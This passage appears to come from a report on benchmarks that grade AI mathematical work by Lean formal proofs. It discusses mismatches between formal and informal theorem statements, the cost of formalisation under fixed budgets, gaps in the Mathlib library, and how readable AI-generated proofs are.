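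Other formal statements match their informal versions less closely. Qiu and colleagues point to a manuscript in the release whose theorem requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles). The Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation, so even a flawless Lean proof may not establish the manuscript's exact theorem. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) reports a similar dispute over OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. That result has about 230,000 lines of Lean, and critics questioned whether the formal statement captures the informal one.

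A benchmark should record who checked each statement as well as whether Lean accepted the proof. In FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 statements came from a public library of formalised conjectures. AI translated the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI warned at launch that its own staff weren't Lean experts and that errors might remain.

### What formal proofs cost

Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than writing it. An OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem was 18 pages long, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The paper cited a deep theorem that wasn't in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, so the Lean version had to include a proof of it from scratch.

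The $300 budget in FrontierMath Erdős must cover both the mathematics and this translation. A system that finds a correct argument but can't formalise it within the budget gets zero, the same score as a system that finds no argument. Scores may therefore understate mathematical ability, especially in fields that Mathlib covers poorly. Evaluators could estimate by how much if they had systems submit an informal proof when the budget runs out and asked experts to read a sample.

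Gaps in libraries also limit which problems a benchmark can include. Problems for Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems should be possible to state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup. Problems from fields that need many new definitions are either left out or more likely to be misstated. Formal scoring also gives no partial credit. A mathematician would value a proof that an Erdős conjecture implies a famous unsolved one, but FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for it.

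A proof that passes a computer check may still be very hard for people to read. Liu reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 consists of about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) compares how people and three AI agents continued the same Lean projects. The median edit to an existing definition or lemma was 20 characters for people and 84 to 150 for the agents. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' edits had no link to anything else they changed in the same step, compared with 38% for people. The researchers suggest that larger, more isolated edits may make code harder to understand, though they didn't test readers. The agents ran on models from before the summer of 2026.

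Bloom himself wrote informal explanations of Astra's five solutions to the Erdős problems. While working through the disproof of Problem 1, he recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. To assess readability, a benchmark could require an informal account with each Lean proof and have experts score its exposition separately, as First Proof does. The experts could skip checking the logic, but they would need to confirm that the account describes the argument Lean accepted.
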